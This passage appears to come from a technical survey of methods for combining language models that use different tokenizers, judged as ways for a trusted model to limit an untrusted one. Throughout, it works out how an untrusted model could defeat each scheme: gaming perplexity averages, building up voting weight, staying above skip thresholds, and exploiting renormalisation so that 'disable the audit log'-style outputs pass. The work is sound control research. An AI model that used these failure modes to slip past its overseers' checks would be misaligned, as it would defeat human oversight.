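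The two exact methods work with different models. Phan and colleagues' method assumes that any prefix of a valid token sequence is also valid. This is true for the tokenizers of Llama 2, the original Mistral 7B and Yi, but not for most newer ones, which first split text into chunks and sometimes need later bytes to decide where to split. For example, OLMo2's tokenizer merges two spaces into one token unless a digit follows. ByteSampler tracks both possibilities until later bytes rule one out, and it supports the tokenizers of Llama 3 and 4, Qwen, DeepSeek, OLMo and GPT-OSS. Neither method supports Gemma 1 to 3 or Kimi K2. Each model is converted separately, so a builder could use one method for the trusted model and the other for the untrusted model.

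### Ensembles and proxy-tuning

Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte probabilities of three small models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo2-1B and Llama 3.2-1B. The ensemble beat the average of its members on all seven tasks and the best member on five. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story, the ensemble scored 75.5% and the best member 72.7%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the ensemble scored 52.6% and the best member 53.5%. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, which was up to 1.4 points per score.

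For each benchmark, Phan and colleagues averaged the predictions of the two best of three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose to 65.4%, from 63.4% for the better model alone. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, one model scored 61.5% and the other 39.0%, and the ensemble scored only 55.8%. Exact conversion removes the losses from misaligned tokens, but it doesn't prevent a weak model from making the ensemble less accurate than the strong model alone. In oversight, the trusted model will often be much weaker than its partner, so this problem will be common.

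The other experiment comes closer to having a small model steer a large one. *Proxy-tuning* takes the difference between a small model's logits before and after instruction training and adds it to the logits of a large model without such training:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{large}} + (\ell_{\text{small, tuned}} - \ell_{\text{small, base}})$$

Hayase and colleagues used two versions of OLMo2-1B to steer Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokenizer is different:

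| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned OLMo2-1B | Proxy-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (following instructions) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

On GSM8K and MMLU, the combination of models with different vocabularies did far better than either the large model or the small tuned one, but on AlpacaEval it only matched the small tuned model. Despite these gains, proxy-tuning sets no limit on the large model. It multiplies each of the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's, then rescales. If the large model gives a harmful continuation a probability of 0.99, and instruction training has halved the small model's probability for it while leaving the alternatives unchanged, the ensemble still gives it 0.98.

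### Scoring text in another model's vocabulary

A builder can also convert one model's predictions to the other's tokens exactly, instead of approximating the conversion with a mapping matrix. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, calculate how likely a model is to produce text that a different tokenizer would split in a given way. When the target vocabulary consists of the first merges in the model's own vocabulary, the calculation is exact and takes one run of the model per token. Models from different developers will rarely have vocabularies related in this way.

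For two unrelated vocabularies, the method converts the model to bytes, then adds the target tokenizer's merges one at a time. If the target vocabulary has the tokens "a", "b" and "ab", the tokenizer produces the token "a" at the start of a text only when the next letter is not "b". The probability of the token "a" is therefore the probability that the text starts with the letter "a", minus the probability that it starts with "ab". Each further merge can require another subtraction, so the number of terms may grow exponentially with the number of merges.

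A faster version uses beam search to find likely continuations up to the next space and subtracts only those. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, converting the model to bytes and back produced token probabilities that closely matched the originals. Scoring one token takes about half a second, which was acceptable for training one model on another's predictions. Gemma-2-2B reached 55.6% on GSM8K after such training, compared with 53.5% for the best earlier method.

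At that speed, scoring one 500-token response would take about four minutes, so the method is better suited to auditing a sample of responses than to real-time control. Leaving out some of the subtractions also makes the result too high, so the errors would loosen the limit if a builder used this version to express the trusted model in the untrusted model's tokens.

### Where the conversion must be exact

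As with translation, a limit needs an accurate conversion of only the trusted model. Even the exact methods ignore the probability that a model assigns to invalid token sequences, and researchers disagree about how large that probability is. Vieira and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B needed 0.53 bits per byte to predict a sample of Wikipedia text when they counted all the likely tokenizations, and 0.66 when they counted only the standard one. But Hayase and colleagues found that beam search, which includes invalid sequences, predicted text no better than ByteSampler, which excludes them.

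Leaving out sequences doesn't loosen a limit by itself, because it only lowers the trusted probability of a text. But ByteSampler then rescales what remains, which can raise that probability. Hayase and colleagues measured this effect by removing the invalid tokens from OLMo2's predictions and rescaling the rest. The 1-billion-parameter model's probabilities for ordinary text rose by an average of about 0.0004 bits per byte, which would loosen the limit by a little less than one bit over a 2,000-byte response. The effect could be larger on unusual text, and a hostile partner might try to steer the conversation toward such text. Since the discarded probability is available at every step, the builder can subtract it from the allowance instead of relying on the average.

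The pairwise check works for byte-pair encoding but not for Unigram or WordPiece, two other common kinds of tokenizer. Several of the fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared are Unigram or WordPiece. Beam search can still approximate the conversion, but Vieira and colleagues expect it to need a large beam for models trained with the same text randomly split into tokens in different ways. An operator can avoid the issue by choosing a trusted model that uses byte-pair encoding. If only the untrusted model uses Unigram or WordPiece, an approximate conversion is enough.

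Sampling settings also change the trusted model's distribution. A temperature below 1, for example, has a different effect when applied to byte probabilities than when applied to token probabilities. ByteSampler can apply such settings to the token probabilities before it adds them up, which reproduces the model's normal behaviour. If the operator's evidence of safety comes from tests at a particular temperature, the ensemble should apply that temperature in the same way.

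Special tokens are a more serious problem because they have to match between the two models. These tokens mark events, such as the end of a turn or the start of a tool call, and have no spelling in bytes. ByteSampler adds them as extra options alongside the 256 bytes whenever the text could end at a token boundary. It automatically matches the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, but the builder has to match the others by hand.

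Suppose the untrusted model has a marker for tool calls and the trusted model has none. If the builder sets the trusted model's probability for the marker to zero, the ensemble can never use a tool. If the builder exempts the marker, the untrusted model alone decides when to call a tool, and the limit does not apply to that decision. One solution is to use a trusted model that has its own tool-call marker and has been trained to use it. Another is to have both models write tool calls as ordinary text for a separate program to read, so the byte probabilities cover the whole command.

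Working in bytes also takes many more steps than working in tokens. Hayase and colleagues counted about 4.5 characters per token in English text, and byte-level generation took nearly five times as long as normal generation in their test. The Comma model's tokenizer averaged about 2.8 bytes per token on the five-language training text that Altıntaş and colleagues used, and Gemma-2's averaged about 4.7.

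Working in bytes adds steps, so the same allowance per step allows a larger total. One bit per token adds up to 500 bits over a 500-token response, but one bit per byte adds up to about 2,260. Dividing the 500 bits evenly among the bytes gives 0.22 bits per byte, which lets the ensemble raise the probability of any single byte by at most 17%. That is very little at the start of a word, where the models choose between different words, and more than necessary near the end, where the remaining letters are almost certain. A budget for the whole response avoids this because the ensemble can use it where the models differ.

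A veto has a similar difficulty with single bytes. In the earlier audit log example, the trusted model gives "disable" a probability of only 0.001, but it may give the letter "d" a much higher one because many harmless words begin with it. A veto that checks one byte at a time could let "d" through and block only a later letter, after part of the word is already in the output.

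## Agreeing on spans of text

Converting models to bytes gives them a common unit, but bytes are so small that generation takes many more steps. Other methods let each model keep its own tokens and require only that the models produce the same text. These methods can compare strings wherever the models' token boundaries coincide, which may be after a single token, a word or a span of several words.

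### One string, two tokenizations

*Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies* (Wicks, Ravisankar et al., 2025) describes Agreement-Based Ensembling, which keeps a shared string, stored as bytes, and a separate token sequence for each model. Until any model ends its text, the shared string is the longest text a model has produced, and the models agree if each one's text is a prefix of it. Once a model ends its text, the shortest finished text becomes the shared string.

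Take the word "tokenization", which one model has as a single token and another writes as "token", "iz" and "ation". The ensemble produces it in three steps:

1. Both models compute their next-token distributions. The first model's best token is "tokenization" and the second's is "token". The second is the beginning of the first, so the pair passes the agreement test and the shared string becomes "tokenization".
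2. The first model has run ahead, so it stalls. The algorithm replaces its vocabulary with one empty token and leaves its score unchanged. The second model has to pick a token that fits the remaining letters, and it picks "iz".
3. The second model adds "ation" and catches up. Both models can now choose again.

In the first step, the algorithm may have to try several pairs of tokens before it finds two that agree. Two vocabularies of 100,000 tokens form ten billion pairs, which is too many to check, so the algorithm sorts each model's tokens by score and starts with the two best. If they disagree, it moves one place down each list in turn and adds the resulting pairs to a queue. It then tries the queued pair with the best combined score. In greedy decoding it stops at the first pair that agrees. Wicks and colleagues used beam search, which kept the five best candidates at each step. An agreeing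 pair always exists if every model can write any string, but the search takes longer when the models' predictions differ. This is one reason they tested the method on translation, which has relatively few acceptable outputs.

The agreement test covers only the letters that both models have written so far, which is a weakness for oversight. In the earlier audit log example, the trusted model gives "enable" a probability of 0.90 and "disable" 0.001. Suppose the trusted model writes "disable" as two tokens, "dis" (0.05) and "able" (0.02), while the untrusted model has "disable" as a single token and gives it 0.99, leaving 0.01 for "enable". With equal weights, the pair "disable" and "dis" scores 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and the pair "enable" and "enable" scores 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.009. A greedy search picks "disable", and the trusted model then has to write "able". If the whole words had been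 compared, "enable" would have scored about nine times higher than "disable". Beam search can correct the mistake if it keeps "enable" as a candidate until the trusted model has scored all of "disable".

Wicks and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. They first combined English-to-German models that they had trained themselves. When the models' vocabularies matched, ordinary averaging was also possible, and it raised BLEU by a mean of 0.16 points, compared with 1.07 for the agreement method. Combining a small English–German model with a large language model raised BLEU by up to 2.7 points over the better of the two.

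Results for other target languages were mixed. The researchers used NLLB, a translation model for 202 languages, Tower, a language model tuned for translation, and Llama, a general one. The table gives the change in BLEU compared with the better model in each pair:

| Pair | Czech | Spanish | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB and Tower | −2.8 | +1.2 | −2.2 |
| NLLB and Llama | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
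| Tower and Llama | +2.1 | +1.0 | +2.1 |

Weak models generally pulled down strong ones. COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, also showed more losses than BLEU did.

In a single example that comes closer to oversight, the models were given the meaningless input "lfg $sqqq". Two of the translation models repeated characters over and over, and Llama replied in German that the original text seemed to be missing, but every pairing of these models copied the input correctly. Wicks and colleagues suggest that a small "guide model" might restrain a larger model's "bad tendencies" in this way. But these models happened to fail in different ways, so each could correct the other's error. The example provides little evidence about a model that consistently favours a harmful output.

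### Whole words

Comparing complete words avoids the problem with "dis". In Hao and colleagues' method, a model whose next token is only part of a word keeps generating until the word is complete. The word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the trusted model gives "disable" a probability of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 before any of it reaches the output. The product can still include some of the probability of longer words, such as "disabled". Many tokenizers attach a space to the start of the next word, so the model needs one more prediction to tell whether the word has ended.

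Each model lists its five most probable words. The method calculates the KL divergence between every pair of lists and keeps the models whose lists are close to at least one other, on the theory that right answers resemble each other more than wrong ones do. It then averages the remaining distributions and picks the most probable word. On GSM8K, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 85.1% together, compared with 82.3% for the best single model.

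If no two models are close, the method keeps them all, and the ensemble can choose a wrong answer because one model is confident in it. In one example, the models were continuing the text "The final option is". One model gave the wrong answer, B, a probability of 0.8, another gave the right answer, D, 0.7, and a third gave the word "actually" 0.75. The ensemble chose B. With only two models, the filter can never exclude either of them, so it offers no protection in the simplest oversight ensemble. Hao and colleagues also warn that collaboration between models might bypass restrictions on what a single model will say.

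### Scoring longer spans

Other methods compare longer pieces of text. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a common procedure in which each model drafts a span, all the models score all the drafts, and the ensemble keeps the draft with the best total. The usual score is perplexity, calculated from the average log-probability that model $m$ gives to the tokens in span $s$:

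$$\mathrm{PPL}_m(s) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t \in s} \log p_m(t)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token, and higher values mean that the text surprised it more.

*Cool-Fusion* (Liu, Quan and colleagues, 2024) uses short segments that end at the first boundary all the tokenizers share. In the paper's example, the text begins "LLMs are", and Llama 3 proposes "not" while Phi-3 proposes "trained". The two models' perplexities average 15.9 for "not" and 152.2 for "trained", so the ensemble writes "not". Shared boundaries make the scores fairer because the first token of a word is usually the hardest to predict, so averaging over more tokens makes a segment look better.

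The best of the three models scored 69.1% on GSM8K by itself. This procedure improved on that score by 8% in relative terms, letting the models choose among their complete answers improved on it by 12.5%, and combining the two approaches improved on it by 17.4%. Generation was about six times slower than with a single model.

SweetSpan, the method of Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hit the Sweet Spot! Span-Level Ensemble for Large Language Models*, uses spans with a fixed number of words. The researchers varied that number for ensembles of four models with about 7 billion parameters each. MBPP is a set of basic Python programming problems:

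| Words per span | GSM8K | MBPP | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 33.5 | 32.5 | – |
| 1 | 45.2 | 38.2 | 51 ms |
| 2 | 44.7 | 35.6 | 22 ms |
| 4 | 45.7 | 34.7 | 13 ms |
| 8 | 46.3 | 33.4 | 8 ms |
| 16 | 46.3 | 34.4 | 5 ms |
| 32 | 45.4 | 34.4 | 8 ms |

Single-word spans worked best for code, perhaps because its strict syntax exposes many errors immediately. Span length made little difference in mathematics, though spans of eight or sixteen words did slightly better. Xu, Chen and colleagues recommend four-word spans for an unfamiliar task.

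Choosing the draft with the lower average perplexity does not limit the untrusted model, because that model can raise the average for the trusted model's draft. Perplexity cannot fall below 1 but has no upper limit, so the average depends mostly on whichever model gives the higher perplexity. This seems to favour caution, since a perplexity of 1,000 from the trusted model raises the average for the untrusted model's draft to at least about 500. But if the untrusted model gives the trusted model's draft a perplexity of 10,000, that draft's average is about 5,000 and the untrusted model's draft is chosen.

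SweetSpan filters out extreme scores, but this could also remove a trusted model's warning about a span. When the highest perplexity for a span is more than ten times the lowest, the filter drops both scores. This helps when a weak model gives good text a bad score. On MBPP, an ensemble of two strong and two weak models scored 35.5% with the filter and 24.6% without it. But if a trusted model were the only one to give a suspicious span a very high perplexity, the filter would drop that score. With only two models, it would leave no scores.

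Lv, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SpecEM*, which they first called SpecFuse, go further and adjust the models' voting weights as the text grows. The models draft segments of up to ten tokens, the length that worked best in tests. A model gains weight when the others prefer its draft:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,e^{\eta\gamma_i}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{N\sqrt{k}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, $k$ is the round and $\gamma_i$ is model $i$'s share of the wins in that round. The method then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. Generation took about 20% longer than with the slowest member alone. Three models together scored 1.5 points higher on MMLU than the best of them alone. A weak member could still lower scores, as when adding Qwen2 to an ensemble of GLM-4 and Gemma 2 reduced one measure of instruction following from 66.9 to 62.1.

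Giving more weight to models that write better drafts is reasonable when all the models are honest, but in an oversight ensemble it would let the untrusted model build up influence with harmless text. If every model preferred the untrusted model's draft in each round, that model would have more than 500 times the trusted model's weight after fifty rounds, or about 500 tokens. The trusted model's vote would then have almost no effect, even if the next segment was the first harmful one. To prevent this, an operator would need to fix the trusted model's weight in advance.

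### Choosing where to combine

Span methods make fewer comparisons because each one covers more text. Yun and colleagues still combine single tokens, but only at selected positions, because combining at every token had damaged long answers. Corrupted characters like those in the "Sofia" example become part of the text that all the models continue from, and such errors are more likely in longer answers. If the risk were 0.5% per token, about 5% of ten-token answers would contain such an error, compared with about 92% of 500-token answers.

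In their method, SAFE, the best-performing model drafts five tokens. The other models split the same text with their own tokenizers and read it in one pass. SAFE then goes through the draft in order and combines the distributions at the first token that meets both of these conditions:

- **The boundaries match.** The text before the token ends at a token boundary in every model, so no model has to continue from a fragment.
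- **The models have not already settled the choice.** SAFE leaves the token alone if it is the top choice of all the other models, or if its average probability across all models is above one half.

The drafting model continues from the new token. Yun and colleagues proved that the second condition never changes the result of greedy decoding, because in either case averaging would select the drafted token anyway. The table shows accuracy averaged over five benchmarks when the models reasoned step by step:

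| Pair | Better model alone | UniTE at every token | UniTE with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 | 82.9 | 75.1 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5 and EXAONE 3.5 | 81.4 | 62.9 | 83.6 |
| InternLM3 and EXAONE 3.5 | 82.9 | 80.3 | 83.1 |

SAFE turned large losses into modest gains while running at close to the speed of a single model. It combined the models at about 5% of tokens in mathematics and 15% in other subjects, where the models had more ways to phrase an answer.

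A token that the trusted model also ranks first raises little concern for oversight, but the one-half rule is less safe. With two models, it accepts a token to which the untrusted model assigns probability 0.999 and the trusted model assigns 0.002. The boundary condition leaves positions that the trusted model cannot influence. If the untrusted model drafts "Inc", "orr" and "ect" and the trusted model uses one token for the word, SAFE can change the draft at "Inc" but not at "orr" or "ect".

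That gap is avoidable, because the trusted model has already processed the draft and calculated a probability for its own token, "Incorrect". A builder could skip the averaging inside the word and still apply a limit or a veto to the whole word without running the model again. GaC's rule doesn't allow this, because an untrusted main model can keep its top probability above the 0.5 threshold and never trigger the combination.

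### Checking a draft from another vocabulary

Yun and colleagues borrowed the idea of checking a draft in one pass from speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up language models. There, a small model drafts several tokens, and a large target model checks them all at once instead of generating them one by one. The usual version is *lossless*, meaning the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the target model had written it alone.

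Standard speculative decoding needs a common vocabulary. Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies*, remove that requirement in three ways:

- **Exact matching of strings.** The algorithm turns the draft into text and splits it with the target model's tokenizer. The target model draws its own token at every position. The algorithm keeps the draft up to the first difference, then adds the target model's token.
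- **Shared tokens only.** The drafting model may use only tokens that both vocabularies contain. The algorithm rescales their probabilities and applies the standard acceptance rule.
- **Rejection sampling on strings.** The algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the ways the drafting model could have produced text that starts with a given target token. It compares the total with the target model's probability for that token and accepts or rejects the token at random accordingly.

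The third method accepts more drafts than exact matching when the models are similar, but it can be very slow. Qwen2-7B can produce "hello" from 14 different token sequences, and adding up their probabilities takes 16 runs of the model. For some longer tokens, Timor and colleagues counted as many as 65,536 sequences.

The acceptance rates depend on how similar the models are. For rejection sampling, the rate is the overlap between the two models' distributions. In the first section's three-token example, the overlap between the trusted model T and the untrusted model U is 0.101, so T would accept about 10% of U's drafts. Exact matching succeeds only when both models independently draw the same token, which T and U would do about 5% of the time. Even two copies of T would match only 58% of the time, because each draws at random.

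The share of vocabulary two models have in common is a poor guide to how often they can use the same tokens. Only 12% of Gemma 2's vocabulary is also in that of Vicuna-68M, a very small model, but the shared tokens included 99% of the Gemma tokens that occurred in fifty summarization prompts. With Vicuna-68M as the drafter, Gemma 2 9B wrote news summaries at 37.5 tokens per second instead of 27.7. But with a Qwen2.5 drafter, Llama 3.1 8B took 81 milliseconds per token on the same task, compared with 37 on its own.

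Lossless decoding is unsuitable as a control method because its output is exactly what the target model would have written alone. The untrusted model therefore adds at most speed when the trusted model is the target, and the trusted model has no effect on the content of the output when the roles are reversed. A useful ensemble needs a looser acceptance rule that admits some text the trusted model would rarely write. It can keep the rest of the procedure, in which one model drafts in its own tokens and another re-splits the text into its own tokens and checks it in one pass.

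Re-splitting can also alter the text. Timor and colleagues found that some common tokenizers do not reproduce a text exactly after encoding and decoding it. They may merge repeated spaces, convert capitals to lower case or remove accents. A trusted model with such a tokenizer would score a slightly different text from the one that reaches the user. This could matter for Python code, where indentation affects what a program does. The builder should therefore test that the trusted model's tokenizer preserves text exactly.

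### How long a span should be

Longer spans give the trusted model more meaning to judge. Xu, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a woman who eats some of her ducks' eggs and bakes with others. With two-word spans, the candidates were "She eats" and "She bakes", which hardly differ as starting points. With eight-word spans, each candidate contained part of a calculation. Similarly, "disable the" could begin a harmless instruction or a dangerous one. The trusted model's probability for "disable" depends only on the text before it, so the rest of the instruction can affect the decision only if the ensemble scores the whole span.

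However, averaging over a long span can hide a single harmful token. Suppose the trusted model assigns a probability of 0.001 to a harmful token and 0.9 to every other token in the span. The perplexity is 1,000 for the harmful token alone, 6.1 for a span of four tokens and 1.7 for a span of sixteen. A harmless span in which every token has a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, which is higher than that of the sixteen-token harmful span. Comparing the lowest token probability in each span would distinguish the two, but it would also flag unusual names and other harmless surprises.

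The system corrects nothing inside a span before the check, so it has to hold back the whole span until the check is complete. Longer spans delay the output more, and if the system discards the whole span when the models disagree, it also loses more of the acceptable text before the problem. Longer spans are also less likely to pass. If the trusted model would accept each token with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, a span of four tokens would pass 81% of the time, a span of sixteen 44% and a span of thirty-two 19%.

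Keeping the draft up to the first rejected token, as in speculative decoding, reduces this waste. But each decision then depends only on earlier text, so the trusted model no longer sees the complete command before deciding. A builder could combine both checks by having the trusted model score the draft token by token, and holding back any text that forms a command until the model has also scored the whole command. The second check adds little computation because the token probabilities already determine the command's probability.

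## Averages, products and minimums of probabilities

Once two models assign probabilities to the same pieces of text, the builder has to choose a rule for combining them. Most of the methods described so far take an average. Robin Chan and colleagues, in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, treat the average as one member of a family, the generalised means, which also includes the product and the minimum. If model $k$ gives output $y$ the probability $p_k(y)$ and has weight $w_k$, and the weights add up to one, the combined probability is

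$$P(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, p_k(y)^{\tau}\Big)^{1/\tau}$$

The value of $\tau$ determines the rule. $Z$ is the sum of the combined scores over all outputs, and dividing by it (renormalising) makes the probabilities sum to one.

| Rule | $\tau$ | Score before renormalising | What the rule minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $-\infty$ | $\min_k p_k(y)$ | Largest max-divergence from the ensemble to any model |
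| Product of experts | 0 | $\prod_k p_k(y)^{w_k}$ | Weighted sum of KL divergences from the ensemble to the models |
| Average | 1 | $\sum_k w_k\, p_k(y)$ | Weighted sum of KL divergences from the models to the ensemble |
| Maximum | $+\infty$ | $\max_k p_k(y)$ | Largest max-divergence from any model to the ensemble |

The product shows where the last column comes from. Let $G$ be the renormalised product. For any distribution $P$,

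$$\sum_k w_k\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, p_k) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, G) - \log_2 Z$$

The last term does not depend on $P$, and the first term is zero only when $P$ equals $G$, so the product is the unique minimizer.

The direction of the divergence explains how the rules behave. The divergence from the ensemble to a model is large when the ensemble often produces outputs that the model gives almost no probability. The minimum and the product therefore concentrate on outputs that are reasonably likely under every model. Chan and colleagues call these two rules consensus-seeking. The divergence from a model to the ensemble is large when the model often produces outputs that the ensemble gives almost no probability, so the average and the maximum spread probability over the outputs that any of the models might produce.

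The minimum and the product both keep the ensemble close to the untrusted model. This outweighs their apparent advantage for control, which requires a small divergence from the ensemble to the trusted model.

### One harmful token under each rule

In the three-token example, the trusted model T gives the two good tokens 0.700 and 0.299 and the harmful one 0.001. The untrusted model U gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Now suppose U becomes more confident and gives them 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.999. With equal weights, the harmful token receives these probabilities:

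| Rule | U gives it 0.90 | U gives it 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 47% | 50% |
| Average | 45% | 50% |
| Product, exponents of ½ | 8.8% | 51% |
| Product, exponents of 1 | 1.8% | 67% |
| Minimum | 1.0% | 50% |

The choice of rule matters a great deal in the first column but hardly at all in the second, where the plain product, with exponents of 1, is the worst of the five. If U lowers the probability of each of the two good tokens to one in a million, the harmful token gets 99.8% under the minimum and 99.9% under the plain product, but 50% under the average.

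The scores before renormalising show what went wrong. Under the minimum they are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.001 in the second. The harmful token's score stays at 0.001, because U cannot raise a minimum above T's probability. But U can lower the scores of the good tokens, and renormalising then scales up whatever is left, by a factor of 10 in the first case and 500 in the second. The plain product has the same property, since multiplying T's probability by a number below one can only reduce it. Both rules start with a perfect limit and lose it when they renormalise. (The average never had one, because half of U's probability always goes into it.)

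Vyas and colleagues prove the general result. For the renormalised minimum of T and U, $Z$ is the overlap of the two distributions, and for every set of outputs $E$

$$P(E) \le \frac{T(E)}{Z}$$

In the example, the bound is 0.001/0.101, or 1.0%, in the first case and 0.001/0.002, or 50%, in the second, and the ensemble reaches it exactly in both. No other rule can stay closer to both models at once. If $P(y)$ is at most $2^k$ times each model's probability, it is at most $2^k$ times the smaller of them, and summing over all outputs gives $1 \le 2^k Z$. An ensemble that must stay equally close to T and U therefore moves far from T when U does. To limit U's influence, an ensemble has to drop the requirement to stay close to U, for example by adjusting the weights to an influence budget or by leaving the minimum unnormalised.

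The bound was useful to Vyas and colleagues because neither of their models was hostile. They split the training data in two and train one model on each half. If a protected book appears in only one half, the other model was not trained on it. Suppose each model has memorised a different text, which it recites half the time, and both otherwise sample from the same distribution. The overlap is then 0.5, and the combined model never recites either text. In general, the combined model's total variation distance from either member is at most the distance between the two members. The overlap here depends on how much two honest models have in common, but in an oversight ensemble the untrusted model can make it arbitrarily small.

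*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same observation about the attention heads inside a single model, whose scores also combine as a product. No head can veto a token unconditionally, because a token with a small product can still rank first if every other token's product is smaller.

Giving the untrusted model less weight makes this harder but not impossible. T's odds against the harmful token are about 1,000 to 1. If U has a weight of $w$ in the product, it needs odds of roughly $1000^{(1-w)/w}$ to 1 in favour to bring the token to 50%. Those odds are 1,000 to 1 at a weight of one half, 10¹² to 1 at 0.2 and 10²⁷ to 1 at 0.1. The last figure corresponds to a gap of about 62 between logits, which an ordinary model is unlikely to produce by mistake. A product with fixed weights is therefore a reasonable defence against an untrusted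 model that sometimes errs, but it offers no guarantee if the operator assumes nothing about that model.

Combining a model with an identical copy should change nothing, and with exponents of ½ it doesn't. Exponents of 1 square every probability, which has the same effect as halving the temperature, even though the copy adds no information. *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (2026), on diagnosis from brain recordings, proves for a simple Gaussian model that exponents of 1 produce overconfidence whenever the experts are correlated, and that the right value then lies between ½ and 1. Language models trained on much the same web pages are surely correlated, which favors exponents below 1. But smaller exponents also weaken the trusted model's low scores, which is why the harmful token gets 8.8% in the table with exponents of ½ and 1.8% with exponents of 1.

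Mismatched vocabularies damage a product more than an average, as the "Incorrect" example showed. Chijiwa and colleagues combined Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B as a product. Their vocabularies have 151,665 and 131,072 tokens, with 63,552 in common. Simple ways of matching the vocabularies failed badly on some benchmarks. Converting both models almost exactly to the shared tokens was about as accurate as converting them to bytes, and faster.

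### Multiplying tokens or whole responses

An ensemble can multiply the models' probabilities and renormalise at every token, or it can multiply the probabilities of complete responses and renormalise once. The results can be very different. To demonstrate this, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". A product of the two resulting distributions should favour physicists who were also authors. The researchers generated 200 completions and scored each one both ways.

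As a check, they scored the completions under a prompt that combined both requests, "My favorite physicist and author is". These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response product and 0.090, indistinguishable from zero, with the token-level product. The token-level product gave too much probability to completions such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." The word "a" scores well at the first step because it is a likely start after either prompt, even though few of the completions that follow it suit both.

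A smaller example shows why this matters for oversight. Suppose an instruction can begin with "Keep" or "Delete", and both models give each word a probability of 0.5. After "Keep", both give "the logs" a probability of 1. After "Delete", the trusted model gives "the duplicates" 0.99 and "the logs" 0.01, while the untrusted model gives "the duplicates" 0.01 and "the logs" 0.99.

| Instruction | Trusted model alone | Token-level product | Whole-response product |
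|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the logs | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| Delete the duplicates | 49.5% | 25% | 1% |
| Delete the logs | 0.5% | 25% | 1% |

(Both products use exponents of 1.) The models agree on the probabilities for the first word, and the token-level product generates "Delete" half the time. The models disagree almost completely about what comes after "Delete", but renormalising discards that information and splits the probability evenly. The whole-response product keeps the disagreement as a penalty on every response that starts with "Delete".

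Multiplying the probabilities of whole responses doesn't restore the trusted model's limit, because the product is also renormalised. Suppose the trusted model gives a harmful response a probability of one in a billion, and the untrusted model gives it nearly all its probability, leaving one in a trillion for all other responses combined. After renormalisation, the harmful response has about 99.9% of the probability. This happens more easily with long responses, because the two models' distributions overlap less as length increases.

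### Correcting the product with sequential Monte Carlo

Nobody can compute the whole-response product directly, because there are infinitely many possible responses. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates it by writing several drafts, or particles, in parallel and keeping track of how well the models agree on each one. Chan and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Start with $M$ empty drafts of equal weight.
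2. Extend each draft by one token, or one byte if the tokenizers differ, drawn from the renormalised combination of the models' predictions.
3. Multiply the draft's weight by the total that the combined scores had before renormalising. This is the information that the token-level product discards.
4. If a few drafts hold most of the weight, draw $M$ new drafts from the old ones in proportion to their weights. Promising drafts are copied and poor ones disappear.
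5. When every draft has ended, choose one at random in proportion to its weight.

In the example above, a draft that starts with "Keep" retains its full weight at the second step. For a draft that starts with "Delete", the scores add up to 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99, so its weight falls by about 98%. As the number of drafts grows, the method approaches the exact whole-response distribution for any of the generalised means.

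Chan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Some ensembles combined one model with itself under two different prompts, and others combined two models under the same prompt. Each test used 100 problems, ten drafts and five random seeds. The measure was expected accuracy, the probability that a response drawn from the ensemble is correct. These are the percentages for Llama with two prompts:

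| Task | Better prompt alone | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 35.3 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 39.3 | 38.1 |
| Writing JSON to a specification | 86.1 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 58.3 | 57.2 | 54.5 | 49.7 | 46.8 |

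Across the three models and five tasks, the minimum beat the better prompt in 9 of 15 cases and the average beat it in 4. No rule helped on MMLU, and on GSM8K every rule made Qwen worse. Pairs of different models produced gains similar to those from pairs of prompts. The gains came mostly from problems that both members sometimes solved, and combining them helped little where one succeeded and the other failed. This is discouraging for oversight, because the trusted model will often fail on the problems for which the operator needs the stronger model.

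The average does poorly for a simple reason. A whole-response average is equivalent to picking one model at random and using its response, so

$$\Pr{}_{P}(\text{correct}) = \sum_k w_k \Pr{}_{p_k}(\text{correct}) \le \max_k \Pr{}_{p_k}(\text{correct})$$
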